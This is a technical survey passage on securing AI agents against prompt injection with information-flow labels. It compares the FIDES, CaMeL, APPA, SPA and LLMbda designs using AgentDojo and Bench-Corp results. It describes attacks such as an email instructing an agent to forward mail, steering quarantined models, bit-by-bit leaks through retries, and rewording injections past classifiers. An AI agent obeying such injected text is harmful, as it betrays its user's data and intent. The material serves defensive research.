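An agent combines a language model with ordinary software. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, divide its tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something, for example by sending an email or running a command. The model only produces text, which may include a request to call a tool. The surrounding program decides whether to make the call.

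Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the usual cycle, called the agent loop:

1. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to call a tool.
3. If the reply is a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and returns to step 1.

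The model's context is the conversation, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and the results of every tool call. Each message has a marker for its source, but the program joins all the messages into one string of text before it queries the model.

Prompt injection takes advantage of this. An attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent is likely to read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In Costa and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to summarize her recent project emails and send the summary to her manager. In one of those emails, the attacker tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The attacker only has to send an email, whereas a Trojan horse in ADEPT-50 was a program that the user had to run.

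*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness to language models having no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Developers mark where outside text begins and ends, and train models not to obey it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, persistent attackers have consistently got past such measures. The paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a program, and enforcing security outside the model.

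### Why an output carries every label in the context

Suppose the context contains the user's request, a public web page and a confidential salary file, and the model writes one sentence. Labeling that sentence lower than the salary file is safe only if the file had no effect on it. A reader can't confirm this from the sentence, because a secret can affect which words the model chooses, or what it leaves out, without appearing in the text.

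A language model processes its context as a stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and mixes information from all of them. No one can yet prove which tokens it ignored. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore concludes that, for now, an output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. If the context contains $n$ messages with labels $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$, then

$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell_n.$$

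This is the high-water mark rule again, with the context as the subject. According to the paper, the resulting "label explosion", familiar from operating systems, makes tracking pointless. Costa and colleagues use the same rule and accept that it may be too conservative. Other researchers try to estimate which inputs influenced an output, but an estimate gives weaker assurance than a join.

### The basic taint-tracking planner

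The planner is the part of the program that decides what to do after each message. Costa and colleagues' basic planner leaves the decisions to the model: it makes whatever tool calls the model requests and stops when the model gives a final answer. To track taint, they added a single label for the whole conversation. When a message with label $\ell$ arrives, the planner updates the label of the context:

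$$\ell'_{\text{context}} = \ell_{\text{context}} \sqcup \ell.$$

The model's next reply gets the context's label. If the reply requests a tool call, the call and all its arguments get that label too. The tool's result gets the join of the call's label and the labels of any data the tool read.

Each label has an integrity part and a secrecy part. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and the join of two labels is untrusted if either one is. Secrecy is a set of people who may read the information, and the join keeps only the readers that both sets share. For example,

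$$(\text{trusted}, \{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}, \text{Caro}\}) \sqcup (\text{untrusted}, \{\text{Ben}, \text{Caro}, \text{Dov}\}) = (\text{untrusted}, \{\text{Ben}, \text{Caro}\}).$$

Schaefer recalled that ADEPT-50 combined access lists in the same way. By default, the developer's instructions and the user's request are trusted and public, so the context starts with the least restrictive label.

Before running a tool, the program checks the call against a security policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

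- **Consequential actions:** the agent may take an action that matters only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send information only if every recipient is one of its permitted readers.

The confidentiality policy does not prevent prompt injection. An attacker could still get the agent to delete a file, for instance, but not to send it to an unauthorized reader. If a program enforces only the consequential-actions policy, the agent can send a secret to an unauthorized reader, but only when nothing untrusted is in the context. Costa and colleagues argue that such a disclosure can be assumed to be intentional. Enforcing both policies gives the strongest protection but also blocks the most work.

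#### An email that blocks a calendar entry

One of Costa and colleagues' examples shows how the basic planner can block an ordinary task. A user asks her agent to read her three latest emails and, if one requests a meeting, add it to her calendar. Alice has emailed to propose a meeting with her and Charlie on Friday at 3 pm. Suppose also that the three emails came from different people, each writing only to the user.

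| Step | Label of the context afterwards | Result under the consequential-actions policy |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | (trusted, everyone) | |
| The model asks to read three emails | (trusted, everyone) | Allowed |
| The emails enter the context | (untrusted, {user}) | |
| The model asks to create the calendar entry | (untrusted, {user}) | Refused |

None of the emails contained an attack, and the model interpreted the request correctly. The program blocks the entry because an email could have prompted it, even though an email is supposed to prompt it in this task.

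The confidentiality policy would also prevent the agent from inviting Alice to the meeting she proposed. She may read her own email but not the other two, so only the user may read all three. If the agent had read only Alice's email, this policy would have allowed it to invite her, but not Charlie.

An ADEPT-50 user could reduce the damage by opening her least restrictive files first. Changing the order doesn't help here, because the agent has to read the emails to determine what to put in the calendar. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, since the correct tool calls depend on what an earlier tool returned.

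The basic planner also blocks some tasks that don't involve this dependence. If the user asks the agent to copy her three latest emails into a message to a colleague, her request alone determines both tool calls, but the planner blocks the second because the context is untrusted by then. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' more advanced planner, can complete this task by hiding the emails' text from the model.

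### The AgentDojo test

Costa and colleagues used the test suite AgentDojo to measure how much ordinary work the policies block. It simulates an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks for it, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a set of injection tasks, each with an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Their first version had 27 injection tasks, and Costa and colleagues count 36.

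AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where the agent will find it while working on the user's task. It pairs user tasks with injection tasks in the same setting. Ordinary code then checks the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated accounts to see whether the user or the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that took over the agent might take over the judge too.

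Costa and colleagues ran the tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o and averaged five runs. In the attack they used, the injected text names the tools the agent should call. AgentDojo has no security labels, so they marked a type of data as untrusted if any injection task used it. For instance, if one attack came through the body of an email, all email bodies were untrusted. No attack could arrive in data with a trusted label, so the results measure how well the checks work when the labels are right. In practice, someone could label an attacker's text as trusted by mistake.

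They also adapted the policies to individual tools. Transferring money, booking a hotel or changing a password required a trusted context. The agent could send an email or create a calendar event if the context was trusted, or if every recipient was a permitted reader and the content included no untrusted link. Under this looser rule, the agent in the calendar example could have made a private entry, but it still could not have invited Alice.

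#### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues excluded cases that AgentDojo had misclassified and found that 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner without policy checks. With checks, AgentDojo still reported 11 successes in travel and 7 in Slack, but they judged that none was a real injection. In some misclassified cases, AgentDojo had counted a tool call that the policy blocked. In others, the policy had allowed a harmless action, such as creating a calendar event with no participants.

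They also excluded attacks that only changed the agent's answer. One injection makes the agent tell the user to visit a particular place because it is gorgeous. This changes no tool call and reveals no secret, so their policies don't cover it. A user who booked a trip on that advice might reasonably consider the attack successful. The policies stopped every injection that hijacked the agent's actions but did not make its answers trustworthy.

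The checks also prevented much legitimate work. These are the shares of user tasks that the basic planner completed with no attack present:

| Setting | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |

The average completion rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, fell from about 82 percent to 41 percent. The bill-paying task shows why the rate fell in banking. The agent has to read the bill to find out what to pay, but reading it makes the context untrusted, and the agent may transfer money only in a trusted context.

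The travel policies explain why the travel results didn't fall. Many travel tasks use only tools that may be called in an untrusted context as long as the calls don't violate confidentiality, and none of the tasks violated it. The agent could therefore read untrusted hotel reviews and still finish its work. The three-point increase is probably due to chance, since the unchecked travel results varied by more than that between runs.

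A stronger model did not recover the lost tasks in banking or Slack. With OpenAI's o1, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, the checked basic planner completed 37.5 percent of banking tasks and 17.1 percent of Slack tasks, almost the same as with GPT-4o. Better reasoning doesn't help much when a task requires the agent to read untrusted data before taking a restricted action.

These results date from 2025, and both models are now old. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.6 Luna without defences. It followed none of the injections in 160 runs of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, or in 60 further runs with five families of attack; the paper gives a figure of 31 percent for GPT-4o. Policy checks would have had no successful attacks to stop in Luna's runs, but would still have blocked legitimate tasks, because they depend on the label and not on whether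 an email contains an attack.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Kravchenko and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna on another benchmark, AgentThreatBench, and attacks succeeded in 17 of 120 runs without added protection. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that a defence that easily stops a fixed set of attacks can still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks.

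### What the guarantee leaves out

Costa and colleagues show that their planning loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the agent's stored data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in their secrets. Now fix a sequence of steps for the agent, and let $g$ be the effect of those steps on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$g(d_1) =_L g(d_2),$$

where $=_L$ means that the public parts are the same. In other words, if the agent takes the same steps, changing the secrets must not change anything public.

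But a secret may influence which steps the agent takes. Suppose that an agent reads a confidential medical result and then opens one public web page if the result is positive and another if it is negative. Each page has its own tool, which takes no arguments, so the confidentiality policy has no arguments to check. Anyone who can see which page the agent opened learns the result. This is an implicit flow, as in Denning's program.

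A stronger guarantee, noninterference, would cover this leak. Costa and colleagues rejected it because once an agent had used a tool to read secrets, it would essentially be forbidden to use any tool that might change public data. They chose the weaker property as a practical compromise, as many earlier systems had. The weaker property also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

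The weaker property allows leaks and still produces false alarms. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a rival tracking system, reports a test in which FIDES detected 17 of 40 implicit flows and wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases where no information had passed.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. The planner normally trusts everything in the user's request. If the user pastes in a stranger's text, the planner also trusts any instructions hidden in it, unless the program gives the user's message a different label.

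### A label that only tightens

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an agent's label can become more restrictive only a limited number of times. Their labels consist of a set of permitted readers $R$ and a trust level $t$. When the agent reads something with readers $R'$ and trust level $t'$, its label becomes

$$(R \cap R',\ \min(t, t')).$$

To count the changes, they add the number of readers to the rank of the trust level, where the lowest level has rank 0:

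$$\varphi(R, t) = |R| + \text{rank}(t).$$

Every change removes at least one reader or lowers the trust level, so $\varphi$ falls by at least 1. $\varphi$ can't go below 0, and with $|U|$ possible readers and $|T|$ trust levels, it starts at no more than $|U| + |T| - 1$, so the label can tighten at most that many times.

In a company with 50 employees and two trust levels, the limit is 51. The same reasoning gave ADEPT-50's limit of 19. The limit is a poor guide to how soon an agent gets stuck, because a single email from an outsider to one employee can both remove the other 49 readers and lower the trust level.

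The paper also proves that no later read can undo a failed check. If an action requires a higher trust level than $t$, then $\min(t, t')$ is also too low. If a recipient is not in $R$, she is not in $R \cap R'$ either. An agent therefore can't make a refused action permissible by gathering more information, and doing so may rule out other actions.

Both proofs follow directly from the rule for combining labels, so they also apply to Costa and colleagues' basic planner. The agent has to recover by some means other than reading, such as approval for a single call. Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, offers the agent a list of authorized ways to continue.

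### How far the comparison with ADEPT-50 holds

The agent's conversation corresponds to an ADEPT-50 job, and the tool results correspond to the files the job opened. The planner's update rule is Weissman's history equation with integrity added. In both systems, the label does not depend on how much of a source was used, and only a new session clears it.

Label creep can also pass from one conversation to the next. In Costa and colleagues' model, data that a tool writes gets the label of the tool call. If an agent saves a note after reading an untrusted email, the note is labeled untrusted, and the context of any later conversation becomes untrusted when the agent reads the note.

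ADEPT-50's mark only labelled new files, so the harm came later, when colleagues couldn't open them. An agent's label, by contrast, can stop the agent itself in the middle of a task, which is closer to self-revocation under LOMAC. But LOMAC's boundary between high and low roughly matched existing file permissions, while an assistant's ordinary work constantly crosses the boundary because people ask it to act on what they receive from others.

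ADEPT-50 users could also limit what raised the mark by lowering a job's clearance with RECLASS. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the agent had no such limit on reading, and the model chose what to read. In one Slack task, GPT-4o requested a list of channels although the user had already named the one she wanted. The list was untrusted, so the request reduced the integrity of the context for no benefit.

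The two systems also differ in why everything read so far may matter. ADEPT-50 could not detect what a program had kept in memory, so it treated the program as if it might still hold something from every file the job had opened. An agent program assembles the model's input itself, and in the basic loop it resends every earlier message at each step. The email is therefore certainly still in the context, and only its effect on the reply is uncertain.

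An agent's designers can leave a restricted email out of the next query to the model, whereas ADEPT-50 could not remove one file's contents from a running program. But removing the email alone would not justify a lower label. Every reply the model wrote after reading the email carries its label too, so the agent's program would also have to remove those replies and the results of any tool calls they requested.

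## Isolating restricted content and lifting its label in AI agents

Keeping an email out of an agent's context from the start is simpler than removing it and every reply based on it. The program stores the text where the main model can't see it and gives the model a name for it. If the model needs to know what the email says, some of the content, or a conclusion drawn from it, has to enter the context. The email's label then restricts the agent unless someone lifts the label.

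### Variables and quarantined models

FIDES, the more advanced planner that Costa and colleagues built, compares the label of each tool result with the context's label. If adding the result would leave the context's label unchanged, FIDES passes the result to the model. If it would make the label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and passes the model only the variable's name. It can do this for each field separately, so the model may receive an email's arrival time while the subject and body stay hidden.

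The model can put a variable's name in a tool call, and FIDES substitutes the stored text just before it runs the tool. The text keeps its own label, as a sealed value does in LIO. A tool call therefore has one label for the decision to make it and another for each argument, while the basic planner gave them all the same label. When a user wants her three latest emails copied into a message to a colleague, the model decides to send the message, and to whom, while the context is still trusted. Only the text of the message is untrusted, and a policy can allow that.

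If she wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. FIDES gives them to a quarantined model, a separate language model with no tools, isolated from the main conversation. The summary goes into another variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of everything the quarantined model read. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

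An attacker can still manipulate the quarantined model's output. In Costa and colleagues' example, an email tells the model to write an empty summary. The colleague would then get a blank message, but the attacker couldn't make the agent forward the mailbox, because the model that read the attacker's email can't call tools.

### Asking a yes-or-no question

The main model can arrange to copy or summarize emails without knowing what they say. But in the calendar task that the basic planner failed, the agent should create an entry only if one of three emails requests a meeting, so the model needs to know whether one does. If it opened the variables to find out, the policy would block the entry, as before.

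FIDES can avoid this by limiting what the quarantined model may answer. With a technique called constrained decoding, software forces the model's output into a format fixed in advance, such as true or false. The task then takes five steps:

| Step | What the main model sees | Untrusted content in the context |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads three emails | Names of variables | None |
| The quarantined model decides whether any email requests a meeting | Name of a variable | None |
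| The main model opens the answer | "True" | One yes-or-no answer |
| The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants | Name of a variable | One yes-or-no answer |
| The agent creates the entry from the extracted details | Confirmation | One yes-or-no answer |

A strict policy would still refuse the last step, because an untrusted answer influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues therefore add a type to each label. They rank types by how much information a value can carry, from yes-or-no answers up through choices from a fixed list to free text. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the join of their security labels and the higher of their types. A yes-or-no answer combined with free text, for example, counts as free text.

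A policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse untrusted text, because the answer is too small to hold an attacker's instruction, such as one to forward an email to a particular address. An answer with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one.

An attacker can still choose the bit by writing an email that makes the quarantined model output "true". The format check can't catch this, because "true" is an allowed value whether or not anyone asked for a meeting. The second query then extracts the attacker's date, time and participants. The policy has to allow these untrusted details, since the details of a real meeting would also come from an email. That seems a reasonable risk for a private calendar entry, but for a payment the untrusted details would include the account number.

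The type also doesn't record how many questions the agent has asked. The join of two yes-or-no types is again yes-or-no, so twenty answers have the same type as one, although together they can distinguish about a million cases. An attacker can use these answers only where the agent's later choices depend on them, but in a long task with many such questions, the attacker has more influence than the label indicates.

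Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that exceptions of this kind are hard to audit. When a small value passes a check, a reviewer can't tell from the run whether it was the harmless answer the designers intended or a real leak. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it, so their results don't measure how well the yes-or-no route works.

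### How many tasks FIDES completed

In AgentDojo, no real injection succeeded against FIDES with policy checks on, but 21 did with them off, because the main model could open a variable, read the attacker's text and keep acting. Hiding text in variables therefore protects the agent only if something stops it from acting after it reads that text.

The table shows the share of user tasks completed with GPT-4o when no attack was present. The last column gives the share of tasks that Costa and colleagues classified as data-dependent, like the calendar task.

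| Setting | Basic planner with checks | FIDES with checks | FIDES without checks | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 65.0% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 63.8% | 42.9% |

With policy checks on, FIDES completed about 52 percent of all tasks, compared with 41 percent for the basic planner. It did worse than the basic planner only in travel, where the policies hardly restricted the basic planner.

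The checks caused a small part of FIDES's losses. Without them, FIDES completed about 61 percent of tasks, while the unchecked basic planner completed about 82 percent. Most of the gap therefore came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. It confused their names and didn't consistently use the quarantined model, even though it could. The reasoning model o1 handled variables better, raising FIDES's travel result with checks from 41 to 68 percent. With o1 and no checks, FIDES was only 6.3 percent behind the basic planner.

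Some of the completed tasks are doubtful, though. Costa and colleagues also tested a planner that could pass variables to tools but could not inspect or query them. It should have failed every task that required reading hidden text, yet it completed about 46 percent of all tasks with checks on. Sometimes it guessed the right argument, sometimes AgentDojo's scoring was incomplete, and in some tasks doing nothing counted as success.

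FIDES also had at least one lucky success. A user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted, but the subject line of the fraudulent transaction was stored in a variable. The model flagged the transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, without reading the subject line, so the context stayed trusted and the policy allowed the password change. By the same reasoning, the agent would have changed the password after a large but legitimate purchase.

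### Writing the plan before the data arrives

In FIDES, the main model still chooses the next step after every tool result and can always decide to open a variable. CaMeL, published in 2025, removes that choice. In CaMeL, a privileged model first turns the user's request into a program (Girrens and Wang, *SPA*, 2026). When the program runs, a quarantined model interprets the untrusted text that the tools return. The privileged model never sees this text, so an email can't add a step to the program.

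The program can include conditional steps, such as sending a warning if an account balance is low. But the privileged model has to write every step before the tools return any data. If a user tells her agent to do whatever is on today's to-do list, the model can plan very little without the list's contents.

Fixing the steps also doesn't protect the values that pass through them. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. The agent reads the bill, extracts the account number and makes the payment as planned, but the money goes to the attacker. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and checks this record against a policy for each tool. Girrens and Wang point out that this protection depends on someone having written each policy correctly. Garby and colleagues report that turning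 the policies on halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

Garby and colleagues describe two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The first works like Austin and Flanagan's five-line program. A program can reveal whether an account balance is above some threshold by skipping an assignment, and then use the result to decide whether to send an email.

The second leak is in the ordinary Python loop that runs CaMeL's program and retries it after a failure. Nothing tracks information in that loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Leaking one bit is usually tolerable, but the loop allows repeated attempts, and a driver that adapts each attempt to the last result can extract the whole secret.

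Both leaks require a program written in a particular way, and CaMeL's privileged model writes the program from the user's trusted request. An attacker would have to influence that model in some other way, such as through a malicious tool's description. The leaks are a good reason not to treat CaMeL's tracking as proven, but weak evidence about how often anyone could exploit them.

### Reading in a disposable branch

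APPA, which Kravchenko and colleagues developed at the company Archestra, keeps the ordinary agent loop and isolates content only when the agent needs to read something risky. The agent then opens a branch, a temporary copy of its conversation. The procedure is close to LIO's `toLabeled`:

1. The main conversation, or parent, fixes the shape of the value that the branch may return.
2. The branch starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and with the parent's label.
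3. The branch reads the risky content, and only its own label becomes more restrictive.
4. APPA checks the shape of the returned value, passes the value to the parent and discards the branch's conversation.

The branch has to start with the parent's label. Otherwise, an agent that had read a confidential salary file could open a branch with an unrestricted label and send the file to anyone from there.

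A returned value may be a yes-or-no answer, a number within set bounds, a choice from a closed list, or a limited collection of these. It cannot be free text. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' examples, a support agent has to read a public web page about a software fault and then update an internal database. The parent asks for a ticket number, a severity and the name of the affected component. The branch reads the page and returns only those three values to the parent.

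Whoever wrote the page can't return an instruction in this form but can get the branch to report a critical fault as minor. Kravchenko and colleagues state that their shape check doesn't make a value true, or even trusted. The value stays untrusted unless whoever deploys APPA decides that a value of this shape, from this kind of source, may count as trusted. If the parent accepts an untrusted value, the parent's label tightens. The check doesn't declassify anything either, because a choice from a short list can still reveal part of a secret.

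Choosing the shape carefully can limit the harm from a false value. In one set of tests, an agent sorting email could label each message only as normal or spam. An attacker therefore couldn't get a message marked important, whatever it said, but the agent also couldn't mark messages that really were important.

Discarding a branch doesn't undo its actions in the outside world, such as sending an email. APPA records these actions in a log that all branches share, so that an agent can't repeat a once-only action by opening a new branch.

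#### Checking a call before it reads

Some tools read restricted data and send it out in a single call. One tool in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. A program that checks only the context's label before the call allows it, because the ledger isn't in the context yet and the label rises only after the email has been sent.

APPA instead uses a declaration of what the tool reads to compute the label the context would have after the call, and checks the recipient against that label. When the tool returns, APPA checks the actual result before adding it to the context. If the declaration was wrong, this second check can keep the result out of the context but can't recall an email the tool has already sent.

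#### Offering a way forward after a refusal

When APPA refuses a call, it lists the authorized ways to continue, called remedy plans. Suppose an agent wants to read a customer's support ticket, which only employees may see, and later report the fault on a public website. Reading the ticket would rule out the public report. The remedy plans can include reading the ticket in a branch or passing it through a trusted program that removes the customer's details. The agent can also accept the restriction and give up the public report. If the agent later needs to email someone outside the company, it can ask for approval of that one message.

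Kravchenko and colleagues tested this on Bench-Corp, their set of 20 simulated office tasks. In one task the agent may send a confidential release code only once, and in another it must log a legal clearance before emailing contract terms. They ran every task five times with each of three models, under ordinary prompts and under prompts that encouraged the model to follow instructions found in documents. The ranges below cover the models and prompts. The last two rows pool both kinds of prompt for GPT-5.6 Luna alone.

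| System | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| APPA | 87–91% | 0% |
| APPA's unguarded control | 88–93% | 30–38% |
| FIDES, two configurations | 36–46% | 26–35% |
| APPA without branches | 56.5% | 0% |
| APPA without remedy plans | 35.0% | 0% |

The full system completed 88.0 percent of tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, far more than it did with either feature removed. The agent remained safe without them, but it got stuck. The comparison isn't perfect, because Kravchenko and colleagues ran the full system earlier than the reduced versions.

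The FIDES figures are much less informative. Kravchenko and colleagues set up both FIDES configurations themselves, and they designed Bench-Corp to test the mechanisms in APPA. The policies they gave FIDES had no rules for once-only actions, required sequences or exact recipients, although the tasks tested all of these. FIDES let through about as many attacks as the unguarded control, which is expected if it had no rule against them. It might have done much better with better policies.

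On AgentThreatBench, which other developers wrote, APPA completed between 64 and 77 percent of tasks, and again no attacks succeeded. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and ordinary prompts, one FIDES configuration completed 72.5 percent of tasks, compared with 64.2 percent for APPA, but had one successful attack in 120 runs.

### Stored values and later requests

Isolation within one task doesn't help if the agent saves an attacker's text and reads it again the next day. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks her agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday she tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed, and the agent uses the text it saved on Monday in the payment.

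The SPA system stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a short description of what it is. On Tuesday, the model that plans the payment receives only the description. It wrote that description on Monday, before any tool ran, so the invoice couldn't influence the wording. If the plan needs the stored value, it must include an explicit step to retrieve it, and the value comes back with its original label. The planning model's context therefore stays trusted no matter how many untrusted values the agent has saved, and those values keep their original restrictions.

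Like CaMeL, SPA writes a complete plan first, but in a much smaller language with six kinds of step. It checks the labels along every path through the plan before running any of it. If a condition depends on a secret, SPA treats everything in both branches as depending on that secret. A plan can't assign to the same variable twice, and a variable created inside a branch disappears when the branch ends. These restrictions rule out the trick with the skipped assignment.

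SPA then refuses Tuesday's payment because a payment requires trusted inputs and the account number came from an untrusted invoice. The refusal is correct under the rules, but it doesn't help someone who has a real invoice to pay. Many ordinary tasks have the same problem. Girrens and Wang converted the AgentDojo tasks into sequences of related requests, and turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. On the original tasks, the share fell from 53.0 to 29.0 percent.

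Girrens and Wang's tests provide little evidence about how much this improved security, because only 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded on the sequences of requests even without label checks. When they let the planning model read stored values directly, the figure was still only 0.6 percent. They acknowledge that their attack, which mostly targets immediate tool results, is a weak test of text that takes effect only during a later request.

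### Endorsing data

Someone has to endorse the account number before the agent can pay Tuesday's invoice. Every design so far depends on endorsement somewhere, although it isn't always easy to see. FIDES endorses a yes-or-no answer through a policy that accepts small types, and APPA endorses a branch's result through its configuration.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, in which every value has a label. A program can copy, clear or continue a conversation, so programmers can build a quarantined model themselves instead of relying on a fixed architecture. A program can raise a value's integrity label only through an instruction called `endorse`, so a reviewer can search for that word and examine each use.

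Machine-checked proofs show that LLMbda programs satisfy a form of noninterference. Because a language model's output is partly random, the guarantee concerns the probabilities of different outputs. Like Austin and Flanagan's guarantee, it doesn't cover what someone learns from a program that never finishes. Endorsement weakens only the integrity part of the guarantee. A program that endorses an attacker's email by mistake may act on bad data, but the mistake doesn't lower the secrecy label of anything else.

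An attacker must also be unable to control whether an endorsement happens. Suppose a program endorses any email that contains the words "checked by the security team". The endorsement instruction is easy to find in the code, but the sender of the email decides whether it runs. The same problem is less obvious when a language model that has read the email decides whether to endorse it.

A classifier that looks for prompt injections could also endorse a document. Costa and colleagues mention a system that treats a document as trusted once it passes this check. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, since the classifier sometimes makes mistakes and an attacker can keep rewording an injection until it gets through.

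Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, within the margin of error, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The result is promising but covers only banking tasks.

### Asking a person

A user can endorse data or approve a single action, and the choice affects how often the agent has to interrupt her. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a restricted tool call. If the agent reads the email without her endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and she has to approve all ten calls. If she endorses the email first, the agent can make all ten calls after one interruption.

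The Prudentia system extends FIDES by telling the model which labels and policies apply and letting it choose how to open a variable. The model must first explain why it needs to open the variable. It can then ask the user to endorse the content or open it without asking. Opening it without asking is better if the agent only has to report what an email says, because it won't need any restricted tools afterwards.

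Kolluri and colleagues counted how many tool calls would have needed approval in the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed an average of 48.2 approvals for the whole set of tasks. Adding labels and asking only when a call broke a policy reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and Prudentia needed 19.2, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 percent compared with 75.7 percent for FIDES.

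That is Prudentia's best result against FIDES. With o3-mini, Prudentia needed about 2.9 times fewer interventions than the agent that always asked, which works out to about 17, so it saved little compared with FIDES. The counts come from automated runs that assume a person would approve every request in a successful task. Kolluri and colleagues didn't count requests in failed tasks, where the agent often kept repeating calls that broke a policy.

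One endorsement can also do more damage than one approval. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list and the user doesn't notice it, endorsing the email turns that item into a trusted instruction. With separate approvals, she would have seen a request to carry it out. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for secrecy because whether someone may disclose private information depends heavily on the situation. Prudentia therefore prompts the user about each disclosure separately.

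#### Why frequent approvals stop working

Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see many security prompts begin to approve them without reading. Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 2,000 comes from an attack. She will see an attack about once every 50 working days, and "yes" is the right answer to all the other requests. Checking each request for half a minute would take her 20 minutes a day and almost never turn up an attack, so by the time one comes, she has long been in the habit of approving.

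It would help to prompt the user less often and to include the source and label of the data in each prompt, not only the name of the tool. But the prompt may also contain text that the attacker wrote to make a harmful request look routine. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to later work.

APPA limits what a mistaken approval can do. Each approval covers one call with its exact arguments and can't be reused after APPA makes that call. If a user approves an email to her lawyer, the agent can't use that approval to send a second message or change the address. Another language model can also approve calls, within limits the administrator sets. Unlike a person, it won't get tired, but it can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to mislead it with the same text that misled the agent.

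### What deployed agents offer

Agents in everyday use mostly rely on asking the user for approval. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, report that GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor can read without permission but needs approval for other tool calls. They say that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also ask before consequential actions. The three products decide when to ask in various ways, but Kolluri and colleagues say the products lack the labels that would show when approval is unnecessary.

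At least one general-purpose framework for developers, Microsoft Agent Framework, supports labels. Its documentation describes mechanisms from FIDES, which Kravchenko and colleagues used to build their FIDES configurations on versions 1.13 and 1.14. One configuration tracked labels and checked tool calls. The other also hid restricted results automatically and used a quarantined model. Developers still have to write the policies, and the Bench-Corp results show that the mechanisms achieve little when the policies don't cover the task.

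Most existing tools also have no labels. APPA marks their results as unknown, because it would block too much if it distrusted them all and offer no protection if it trusted them. The agent can continue until it attempts an action for which the label matters. APPA then runs an approved procedure to determine the label, or refuses the action if no such procedure exists. A company can therefore start by labelling the few tools that send money or data out.

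Many agents reach their tools through a gateway that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. APPA can check tool calls and their results at this gateway without changing the model. It can support branches only if it also controls what goes into the model's context. A company that runs only the gateway can therefore block a dangerous call but can't give the agent an isolated branch for reading restricted content.

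## Labelling only the inputs that influenced an output

An alternative to isolating restricted text is to leave it in the main model's context and attach fewer labels to the output. If an agent reads ten documents but needs only two for its answer, joining the labels of all ten restricts the answer more than necessary.

### Searching for a smaller context

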